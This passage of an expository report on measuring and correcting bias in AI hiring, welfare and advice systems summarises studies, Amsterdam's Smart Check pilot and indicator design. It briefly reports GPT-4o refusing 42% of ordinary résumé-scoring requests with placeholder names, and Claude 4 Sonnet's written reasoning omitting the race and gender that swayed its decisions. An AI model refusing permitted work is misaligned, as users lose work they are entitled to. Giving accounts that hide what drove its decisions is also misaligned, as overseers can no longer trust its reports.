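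A model's answers can also match a country's by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models asked about different countries gave nearly the same answers for all of them, close to the middle of the scale. Countries whose real answers are near the middle will then look well represented. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares countries' World Values Survey answers with each other and finds that most correlations are between 0.7 and 0.95. A correlation of 0.8 between a model and Denmark may therefore reflect opinions that most of the world shares. Testers should always compare a model's score for one country with the scores the same answers would get against other countries.

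For a service that gives advice, a survey is at best a first check. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations. A more direct test is to ask the model the kind of question people bring to the service. For example, a user who doesn't say where they live might ask how to tell their parents that they are changing careers. Readers from several cultures then mark whether the answer assumes that adult children decide alone. The indicator is the share of answers that make such an assumption without stating it or asking the user about it.

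### Whose values should a model match?

Scoring a model by how far its answers are from the national average assumes that the average is the right answer. This suits some tasks, such as predicting how a typical customer in Jordan would react to an advert, but the average is a bad target for advice. A young gay man in a conservative country gains nothing from a model that repeats the majority's view of him. The average may also be an opinion that nobody holds. If half of a country's people rate abortion 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10, the average is 5.5.

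*Multilingual != Multicultural* instead defines alignment as reproducing the whole spread of views in a population. To measure this, a tester asks each question many times and compares the shares of each answer:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |model's share − population's share|

Suppose 30% of a population strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 20% strongly disagree. The distance between these responses and those of a model that always answers "agree" is ½ × (30 + 70 + 20 + 20) = 70%. Matching the population's spread of opinion is a sensible goal for simulating a survey. In a conversation, it would mean giving each user an opinion picked at random, so it makes more sense to test whether a single answer describes the main views fairly.

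Other questions should have no cultural target. Whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit, or whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, doesn't depend on what the user's compatriots believe. An operator can reasonably set a different aim for each type of task: local accuracy about customs, a fair account of the disagreement on contested moral questions, and the same answer for everyone on facts and rights. It should sort the questions into these types before it calculates any distance.

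Nations are also poor proxies for cultures. Ousidhoum and colleagues tested questions about Singapore in four of its languages, and GPT-4.1 scored 85% in English, 81% in Mandarin, 77% in Malay and 65% in Tamil. A single score for Singapore would hide this 20-point gap, and a single score for Tamil would also mislead, because the model scored only 39% with Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka. Combining language and country still leaves out religion, generation, and whether people live in a city or a village. National surveys are popular mainly because the data already exist. An operator that has asked its users about language and religious practice can group them by their answers instead, and should report how much people within each group disagree.

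### Writing that grows alike

A model's suggestions can each be harmless but together make people write more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

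To measure similarity, Agarwal and colleagues turned each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They compared essays on the same topic by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a result of 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country. This is hardly surprising, since the same model wrote 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans' text.

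The suggestions shifted Indians' writing towards that of unaided Americans more than they shifted Americans' writing towards that of unaided Indians, with effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the email, which mentions no food or festivals, accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

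People's choice of topic changed less. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas rose only from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. Their descriptions changed more, losing cultural detail. Indians writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned the goddess Lakshmi and the worship of cows, while those with suggestions tended to write about family gatherings, sweets and joy.

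The statistics are less certain than they look because the test of the similarity scores treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the 2,784 pairs without suggestions come from only 53 people. A tester who repeats the experiment should estimate the margin of error by resampling people rather than pairs. GPT-4o is also an old model. The study covers only one sitting, so it doesn't show whether people drift further towards the model's style over months or learn to ignore it.

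### The effective number of categories

Many services produce text without any human draft to compare it with. For these, a tester can sort the outputs into categories and calculate how varied they are. Suppose a school asks a model for 100 stories about a family celebration, and readers sort them into four cultural traditions. Counting the traditions gives 4 even if three of them hardly appear. The effective number corrects for this by taking the exponential of Shannon entropy, the same measure of spread as in the stratification index:

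effective number = exp(−sum over categories of p × ln p)

where p is a category's share. With shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150 = 0.587, and exp(0.587) is about 1.8. The stories are only as varied as if they came from 1.8 equally common traditions.

| Shares of the four traditions | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10% | 3.6 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5% | 1.8 |
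| 100, 0, 0, 0% | 1.0 |

The number is easy to track from one version of a model to the next, but it depends on the categories. Splitting "South Asian" into five traditions can raise it without any change in the stories, so the tester has to set the list of categories in advance. The number also doesn't show which tradition dominates or whether the mix has any relation to the children in the school. It is 1.8 whether the 85% are Christmas stories or Diwali stories.

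The effective number also depends on the level at which it is calculated. If a model gives children in each of four equal-sized communities stories only about their own community, the effective number is 4.0 for the whole service but 1.0 for each child. An operator that wants people to encounter other traditions should also calculate it per user.

The most serious gap is that the effective number doesn't measure accuracy or respect. A Diwali story counts as a Diwali story even if it leaves out the worship, gets the festival wrong or mocks it. One remedy is to have members of each tradition read the stories and to count only those they accept. Suppose the 100 stories are divided 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four traditions, and readers accept 38, 24, 8 and 2 of them. The effective number drops from 3.6 to 2.8. The acceptance rates show where the model needs work, since they fall from 95% for the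 most common tradition to 20% for the rarest.

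## Finding the cause of a gap and correcting it

The right correction depends on the cause of the gap, which a breached indicator doesn't show. If a model has learned from biased ratings, for example, moving its threshold doesn't remove those ratings, and the next version can still learn from them. Suppose an employer's quarterly check gives women an impact ratio of 0.72, below the employer's limit of 0.8.

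### From the indicator to the cause

The tester should start by checking the count, because counting errors are common and easy to fix. Someone may have merged two vacancies or recorded withdrawn applications as rejections, or fewer men may have stated their gender than last quarter. The gap may also be small enough to be due to chance.

If the gap is real, the tester follows the applicants through the process and calculates a ratio for each stage:

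| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements | 800 of 1,000 | 784 of 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Software's score | 400 of 800 | 294 of 784 | 0.75 |
| Recruiter's choice | 300 of 400 | 216 of 294 | 0.98 |

The three ratios multiply to 0.72. Nearly all of the gap opens when the software scores people, so training the recruiters would achieve little.

The next suspect is the label. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, show how much of a label's bias reaches the model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions staff's scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. Then they added points to men's scores, subtracted points from women's, and trained models on the result. The models read the applications as embeddings, or lists of numbers. For bias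 that depends only on gender, the researchers prove that

model's gap = gap with unbiased labels + bias in the labels × how far the features reveal gender

The gap is the average difference in score between a male and a female version of the same application. Here, the estimated probability that the applicant is a man differed by 0.91 between the two versions. So if the labels favour men by 2 points, the model favours them by about 1.8 points (2 × 0.91) more than it otherwise would. At the largest bias in the experiment, 5 points, admitting the top 20% meant admitting almost no women.

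Even with unbiased labels, the model favoured women by about 0.6 points, though this estimate is uncertain. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed part of the applicants' academic record, and the model used gender as a proxy for the missing information. They suggest that a similar omission, and not only biased hiring decisions, could explain the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool. A tester can check for this by adding the missing job-relevant facts. If the gap closes, the label may be sound.

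The tester then looks for proxies for gender by trying to predict it from the features and by changing suspicious features one at a time, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's model.

### Separating the paths from gender to score

A gap can combine several effects that call for different corrections. Causal decomposition estimates each of them separately. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the effect of gender on a résumé's score into three paths:

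total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Here, the qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are the applicant's name and home state in the US. Suppose a model lowers men's scores by 3 points directly because of their gender, raises them by 2 points because men have longer experience, and raises them by 1 point because of their names and home states. These effects add up to zero, so an impact ratio would show nothing wrong.

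To estimate the paths, a tester needs résumés in which these facts occur together as they do in real life. Swapping the name on an otherwise unchanged résumé breaks those connections. Yu and colleagues therefore generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics and had models score them from 0 to 100. For the qualification path, they estimated how men's average score would change if men had the education and experience of comparable women but kept their own names and states. The result depends on whether the proxies change before or after the qualifications, so they averaged the results from both orders.

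Researchers tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (gender or race). Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 of them. In six, direct and indirect effects cancelled out and left a total effect close to zero. Adding a photograph to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé didn't state the protected attribute. They conclude that the models inferred it, but this result needs caution. If a résumé's qualifications, name and address stay the same, so does its text, and the model receives the same input whatever the attribute. The "direct" effect probably comes from details that were lost when the estimation grouped rare values, such as uncommon first names, into broader categories. The split between qualifications and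 everything else is therefore more informative than the split between direct effects and proxies.

Even an effect that occurs through qualifications isn't automatically acceptable. If women have fewer years of experience because they took career breaks, the employer still has to show that the extra years make people better at the job. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that another employer or country might classify the features differently.

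### Changing the target, the data or the features

Corrections at this stage address the cause and usually carry the least legal risk, because the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. The best evidence comes from the US health software, where predicting flare-ups of illness instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The drawback is that someone has to find and record a better target.

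If no better label exists, the developer can restrict the model's inputs. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 measures that matter to the decision, such as grades in relevant courses, and had a language model score every application on them. Models trained on these scores showed almost no gap between male and female versions of an application, even when the labels were heavily biased. They also selected the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring classes of all the methods compared.

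That comparison favours the rubric somewhat, because the staff who helped write it also supplied the scores treated as correct. A rubric also can't protect against bias in how much weight each legitimate factor gets. When the researchers made the labels favour economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the rubric models still passed the paired test, but the quality of the admitted class fell.

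Two other methods did worse. Orthogonalisation adjusts the features until they no longer correlate with gender. This pushes each group's share of admissions towards its share of applicants, even if one group is better qualified, and Isley and colleagues warn that US courts could treat it as illegal "balancing". Marginalisation scores a male and a female version of each application and averages the two. This guarantees a perfect result in a paired test, but that result doesn't prove the correction worked. Gender had been a proxy for missing evidence that favoured women, so averaging it out penalised them and weakened the admitted class.

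### Changing the training, the model or the threshold

A developer can also make the gap part of what training minimises:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ gives the gap more weight and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The finished model doesn't need gender as an input, but it may use other traits as proxies for it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) illustrated this with invented hiring data in which hair length was irrelevant to the job. A model trained to close the gender gap favoured long hair, which helped some long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. The tester should therefore check which individuals gain and lose, as well as the averages.

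Searching for another model is often a better way to reduce a gap. Developers can train hundreds of models that are almost equally accurate but make different errors, and choose one with a smaller gap. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) argues that companies should have a legal duty to do so. A US employer that refuses such an alternative can already lose a disparate-impact case.

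The main risk is picking a model whose measured gap is small only by chance. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points, the smallest measured gap will be about 5 points. The developer needs to measure the chosen model again on fresh data.

The simplest correction is to set a separate threshold for each group, which an operator can do without retraining the model. In the training programme from the section on outcome indicators, a lower threshold for applicants from the routine group closed both gaps in error rates at an estimated net loss of €30,000. For a given score, separate thresholds generally close a gap in selection rates with the least loss of accuracy.

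Separate thresholds for different groups carry the greatest legal risk. Since 1991, US law has explicitly banned different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment tests. EU law allows positive action for women only within narrow limits. These rules don't cover class, so a training programme can usually set separate thresholds by parental occupation.

### Removing names and other signals

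Whether removing names works depends on how the bias arises. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested two interventions in Japanese with 60 résumés, 12 pairs of names and five language models. Without intervention, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with men's names. Instructing the models to ignore gender made no significant difference, but automatically removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap.

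That second result was guaranteed because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical. The result confirms that the models were reacting to the names, but real applications from women and men also differ in other ways. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name, so the researchers left it out of that part of the analysis. An employer should check for refusals before relying on a filter that replaces names.

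After Isley and colleagues neutralised names, pronouns, titles and gendered organisations in the American admissions data, other traces of gender remained. A model given one woman's application and one man's could still tell which was which 81% of the time.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found that language models added traces of gender to the résumés they wrote. The researchers gave the models 30 real but anonymous German job-seeker profiles, each under 40 different names, and asked for a résumé. They then deleted the personal details and neutralised gendered word endings. A simple classifier that looked only at individual words still identified the gender of the assigned name in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini's, compared with 50% for guessing.

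Much of the gender signal came from a choice between near-synonyms. The models tended to call women *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, while ChatGPT tended to call men *Fachmann*. The researchers replaced *Fachmann* and its feminine form with a shared term, but the presence of that term still indicated a man. Classifiers performed at or near chance when using the text to distinguish names typical of Turkish families from those typical of German families.

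Leininger and colleagues stress that recoverable gender isn't evidence of biased decisions. A ready-made language model that reacts to names may never respond to the word *Fachkraft*. A model trained on biased labels is more dangerous, because training teaches it to use any signal that predicts those labels. Removing names is therefore an easy and sensible precaution with a ready-made model, but a weak one with a model trained on biased labels.

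Hiding applicants' identities can also hurt the candidates it is meant to help. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) found that French employers who volunteered to receive anonymous résumés became less likely to interview minority candidates. One explanation is that employers had been making allowances for gaps in a résumé when they knew the applicant's background.

### Changing what a language model does with gender

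Besides telling the model to be neutral, an operator can change the prompt in other ways, such as asking for reasons before the answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found such changes unreliable. Their prompts all included a warning against bias, and in simple tests the models showed little bias. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in favour of Black applicants in three leading commercial models of the time. Asking for reasons first removed these gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants brought them back. Gaps by gender followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller and favoured women.

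Reading a model's stated reasons cannot replace testing its decisions for bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them.

They had more success with editing the model's internal representation of gender. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The method has three steps:

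1. Run the model on texts about men and texts about women, and average the activations for each. The difference between the averages gives a direction that represents gender.
2. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
3. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else alone.

new activation = old activation − (position along the gender direction − midpoint) × gender direction

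If texts about women average 2 on this direction and texts about men average 6, the edit moves every applicant to 4, including one who started at 5.5. The researchers did the same for race, in every layer of four open models. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni network of a historically Black college, although the researchers had derived the direction from a separate set of invented cases.

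The edit lowered scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of most commercial models don't have. The legal risk is probably low, because the edit applies identically to every applicant. The study covered only two genders and two races. Removing a model's internal representation of gender also won't necessarily stop it from scoring applicants lower for career breaks.

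### Human reviewers

Operators often add a human reviewer as a safeguard, but the evidence that reviewers correct bias is poor. Doctors who could override the US health software corrected little or none of its bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose applicants with AI recommendations that varied in racial bias. They chose White and non-White applicants equally often when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice, but when the advice was severely biased, they chose the group it favored up to 90% of the time.

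People can absorb bias from a tool that makes no recommendation. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people used an autocomplete tool to write assessments of two applicants, Jennifer and John, for a job as a financial analyst. When the tool suggested words such as "analytical" and "ambitious" for Jennifer, people rated her as more competent, chose her as leader and offered her more money, but were less willing to work with her. The experiment aimed to reduce bias, but a tool that suggested "supportive" and "empathetic" for her could presumably increase it.

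Human review is more likely to help if the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the score and has information that the model lacks. Reviewers also need to see some rejected applicants, because checking only the people the software selected won't find anyone it wrongly rejected. The operator can measure how well review works by planting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers reverse for each group. Review takes staff time, which reduces the time saved by using the software.

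### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried most of these safeguards together. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did. It had plenty of guidance, including its own *Fairness Handbook* from 2022. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) lists the handbook among several such frameworks in the Dutch public sector.

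Amsterdam's welfare model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports points out two weaknesses in those data. The label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, as the city admitted, and more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

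These are the first model's results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. On the third measure, which covers only people who had given no cause for investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The city's choice was defensible, but it made the problem look smaller. On the last measure, the model was harsher on Dutch applicants.

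People with a non-Western nationality fared worst, with almost twice the share of wrong flags. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, which makes some cases count more than others. A common formula is

weight = number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated ÷ actual number of cases

If the data include 240 non-Western applicants worth investigating and the expected number under the formula is 200, each counts as 0.83 of a case. The city gave less weight to non-Western applicants worth investigating and to Western applicants not worth investigating, and more weight to the other two combinations. In a retest, the gap in wrong flags nearly vanished. But the gap in the last measure grew, as did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city hadn't looked for.

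The city also planned for human review. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, describes a process in which one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. Staff would also be trained not to trust the model too much.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. The bias changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating.

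Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Overcorrection for nationality may be part of it, but it can't easily account for gender. The first model had wrongly flagged men more often, and that gap remained after the reweighting. It reversed only in the pilot, so the applicants, the investigators' judgements or chance must have played a part. As a rough test of chance, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would give a z of about 1.8, just short of statistical significance. The excess of flags came from a threshold that was too low, probably because the model had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating.

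Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about another year, but acknowledged that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

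Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the model before relying on it and for publishing enough for outsiders to check. Its experience shows that a correction that works on old data still needs a live trial. The trial needs stopping limits set in advance and enough cases to tell a reversal from noise.

### Does correction cost accuracy?

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward County data to compare rules for detaining defendants before trial. They estimated that equalising false positive rates by race would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7%, compared with using a single risk threshold for everyone and detaining the same number of people. About 14% of those detained under the equalised rule would be low-risk.

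In other studies, correcting the gap barely reduced accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) examined models for public services, including education and housing safety, in which an agency could help only a limited number of people. The researchers were able to make true positive rates much more equal across groups with a negligible loss of precision. A model often gives many candidates near the threshold almost the same score, so choosing differently among them has little effect on precision.

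Both results depend on the labels being right. In the admissions study, models with all the available information predicted the biased scores best, but the rubric models were closest to the original scores. A developer who judged the models on the biased scores would have concluded that fairness reduced accuracy, when it had increased it. So before rejecting a correction because it reduces accuracy, an operator should measure the loss against a second source of truth. If the labels are trustworthy and the loss remains, somebody accountable has to decide whether the correction is worth it.

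### Making everyone worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many fairness methods "level down", closing a gap by harming the better-off group without helping anyone. In the training programme, the software selected 80% of qualified applicants from the professional group and 65% from the routine group. Rejecting another 75 qualified applicants from the professional group would bring both rates to 65%, so the indicator would show no gap even though nobody else from the routine group had gained a place.

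Closing a gap by making one group worse off is easier to defend when places are limited, as with a job with one vacancy, because one group's loss is another's gain. That defence is much weaker for medical screening or fraud checks, where better service for one person needn't mean worse service for another. Equalising wrongful investigations by investigating more innocent people would be absurd, but it would have satisfied Amsterdam's measure.

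To prevent levelling down, where a gap narrows because the better-off group does worse, the operator should set a minimum for each group's rate as well as a limit on the gap. For example, it could require the true positive rate to rise for the worse-off group without falling for any other group, and require a stated reason for any exception. It should report each group's rates before and after the correction, since levelling down can't be detected from the gap alone.

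### When not to automate

Some systems cannot be corrected, because no trustworthy label exists to measure the correction against and nobody can create one. The case for abandoning such a system is stronger if its errors do serious harm and it barely improves on the existing process. All of these conditions held in Amsterdam.

The problem is worse when the target is rare, because most flags can then be wrong even if every group has the same error rates. The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, called the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 applications, it would flag 24 fraudulent and 97 honest ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

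The strongest argument against rejecting a biased model is that people are biased too. Amsterdam's own tests found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, yet the city went back to relying on those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision", and he has a point. An operator that rejects a model should apply the same indicators to the human process. Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed its promised report on caseworkers' bias.

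Sometimes it is better to change the task. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could still overlook some groups more than others, but people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

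## A set of indicators for an AI service, and how such sets fail

Amsterdam could stop its fraud model because it had counted the wrong flags in each group during the pilot. A service in daily use needs such figures continuously, but few enough that someone will read them. For example, a hypothetical city trains unemployed adults. A language model answers their questions and helps them apply, a scoring model ranks the applications, and staff offer places to the highest-ranked applicants. The city wants to know whether the service works for women and men, for people from working-class homes, and for people who speak another language at home.

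### Input, process, output and outcome

Input indicators describe what goes into a service, such as each group's share of the training data or the languages the design team speaks. Process indicators cover what the operator does, such as how many bias tests it runs or how many complaints it answers on time. Output indicators cover the system's decisions and the text it writes. Outcome indicators cover what happened to people, such as whether they finished a course and found work.

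Process figures are easy to collect and almost entirely under the operator's control, but on their own they are weak evidence that decisions are fair. The city could run a bias test every month and answer every complaint within 20 days while its model kept turning down qualified people from working-class homes. Nobody has to act on a bad test result, and people complain only if they suspect that something went wrong.

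Outcomes matter most, but they take time to appear and have many causes. If women find less work after the course, local employers may be responsible. The city therefore also needs output indicators, which are better evidence of how the software behaves.

### Losing people before any decision

Most of the usual indicators start with people who have applied. These invented figures for one year start earlier:

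| Stage | Main language at home | Another language at home |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible residents | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Start an application | 1,600 (20%) | 240 (12%) |
| Submit it | 1,360 (85% of those who start) | 156 (65%) |
| Receive an offer | 680 (50% of those who submit) | 78 (50%) |

The impact ratio for offers is a perfect 1.00. Yet 8.5% of eligible residents who speak the main language at home get a place, compared with 3.9% of the others. The whole gap arises before the model scores anyone. Some of it may be harmless, since the groups may not want training equally often, but it is hard to explain a 20-point difference in how many people abandon the form that way.

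### Ten indicators for the training service

Each indicator needs seven fields: the quantity, the population, the data source, the threshold, the interval between checks, the person responsible and the action to take after a breach. The population needs particular care, because reported drop-out falls immediately if the city stops counting people who close the form on its first page.

All the results and limits below are invented.

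| Quantity and population | Kind | Source and interval | Limit | Latest result | Person responsible and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints answered within 20 days, by home language | Process | Complaints log, quarterly | At least 90% in each group | 96% main, 95% other | Office manager adds staff |
| Eligible residents who start an application, by home language | Outcome | Census estimate and website log, yearly | Ratio of at least 0.8 | 20% main, 12% other: **0.60** | Outreach lead recruits through community groups |
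| Applicants who give up before submitting, by home language | Outcome | Website log, monthly | Gap of at most 10 points | 15% main, 35% other: **20 points** | Service designer watches people use the form and rewrites it |
| Wrong answers from the language model, by language | Output | 200 real questions per language, marked by native speakers, quarterly | At most 10% in each | 6% in the best, **15%** in the worst | Digital lead sends questions in that language to human advisers |
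| Offers among all who submit, by parental occupation | Output | Decision log, quarterly | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.86 | Admissions head traces the gap stage by stage |
| Offers among qualified applicants, by parental occupation | Output | Random sample of low scorers admitted anyway, yearly | Gap of at most 10 points | 79% professional, 72% routine | Admissions head has the supplier correct the model |
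| Decisions that change with the gender of the name | Output | 1,000 pairs, at every model change | At most 2%, with no significant lean | 1.2%, no lean | Digital lead restores the previous model |
| Appeals that succeed, by parental occupation | Outcome | Appeals log, half-yearly | Gap of at most 10 points | 25% professional, 45% routine: **20 points** | Appeals officer rechecks rejections that nobody appealed |
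| Trainees in related work after six months, by gender | Outcome | Survey, yearly | Gap of at most 10 points | Men 58%, women 52% | Placement lead reviews partner employers |
| Effective number of home languages among people offered places | Diversity | Application form, yearly | At least 2.0 (2.2 among eligible residents) | **1.6** | Service director reviews outreach language by language |

The table has no input indicator, because a better-balanced training set matters only if it improves the results above. The scoring model passes every test here, but the service still fails people who speak another language at home. The wrong answers and the form are the obvious problems to address first.

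The effective number of languages partly repeats the finding on access, but it can also show how evenly places are spread among the other languages, which the other rows do not. In this example, the 78 places for speakers of other languages are spread evenly over four languages. If all 78 went to speakers of one of them, every ratio between "main" and "other" would stay the same, but the effective number would drop to 1.4.

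The success rate of appeals is hard to interpret without knowing how many people appeal. Suppose 12 of every 100 rejected applicants from professional homes appeal, but 4 of every 100 from routine-job homes. A high success rate in the second group could mean that the first decisions were worse for them, or that only people with very strong cases appealed. Either way, some people who would have won probably never appealed, which is why the action for this indicator is to recheck rejections that were not appealed.

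### Setting the limits

An operator can base a limit on a rule of thumb, the process the software replaced, or the number of people harmed. The old process is often the most useful guide. If caseworkers had a gap of 6 points, a limit of 10 would let the software do worse than they did without anyone having to act. Counting people helps with absolute limits. At 500 questions a month in one language, a 10% error rate means 50 people get wrong answers, and the city can consider whether it would defend that figure in public.

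A limit also has to allow for chance variation. If two groups each have 30 applicants a quarter and a true selection rate of 50%, their impact ratio falls below 0.8 by chance in more than a third of quarters. With 300 applicants in each group, this happens in less than 1% of quarters. A small service should check the ratio yearly, or else use a low quarterly ratio as a reason to start an inquiry and apply a stricter test before suspending the system.

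### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace the model behind a service without the buyer noticing. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to require suppliers, by contract, to announce changes. The city should also record the model version with every decision. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 bias audits they could find under New York City's Local Law 144. Without version numbers, they struggled to interpret changes in a tool's impact ratios from 2023 to 2024.

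A fixed set of test applications helps to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the applicants. The city could write 400 applications, half of them with parents in routine jobs, and rerun them every week. Because the applications stay the same, any shift in decisions beyond the model's usual random variation comes from the model or its settings. Suppose that after an update, the model rejects 24 applications from the routine-job group that it used to accept and accepts 6 that it used to reject. McNemar's test gives (|24 − 6| − 1)² ÷ 30 = 9.6, which is clearly significant.

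If the changes in the professional group are 14 and 13, the update has mainly hurt one group, and the city can go back to the old version before the new one has handled a whole quarter of real applicants.

If the live figures change while the results on the fixed set stay the same, the applicants or the staff have probably changed. The city should keep the set away from the supplier, who could tune the model to it, and replace some of the cases each year.

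### Employers who decide the law doesn't cover them

Under Local Law 144, a city required employers to publish an indicator, but few did. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give a score. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply without telling anyone, and one with poor figures has the most to gain from doing so, so the published results are likely to look better than the rest. In the reports from the students' search, 96% of the impact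 ratios were above 0.8.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by Timko and Schmidt from a firm that sells bias audits. The agency had checked 32 companies that published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

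In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then the agency's head, told the city council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. That was true but uninformative, given where most of the test calls went. Mayuga also said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for this law.

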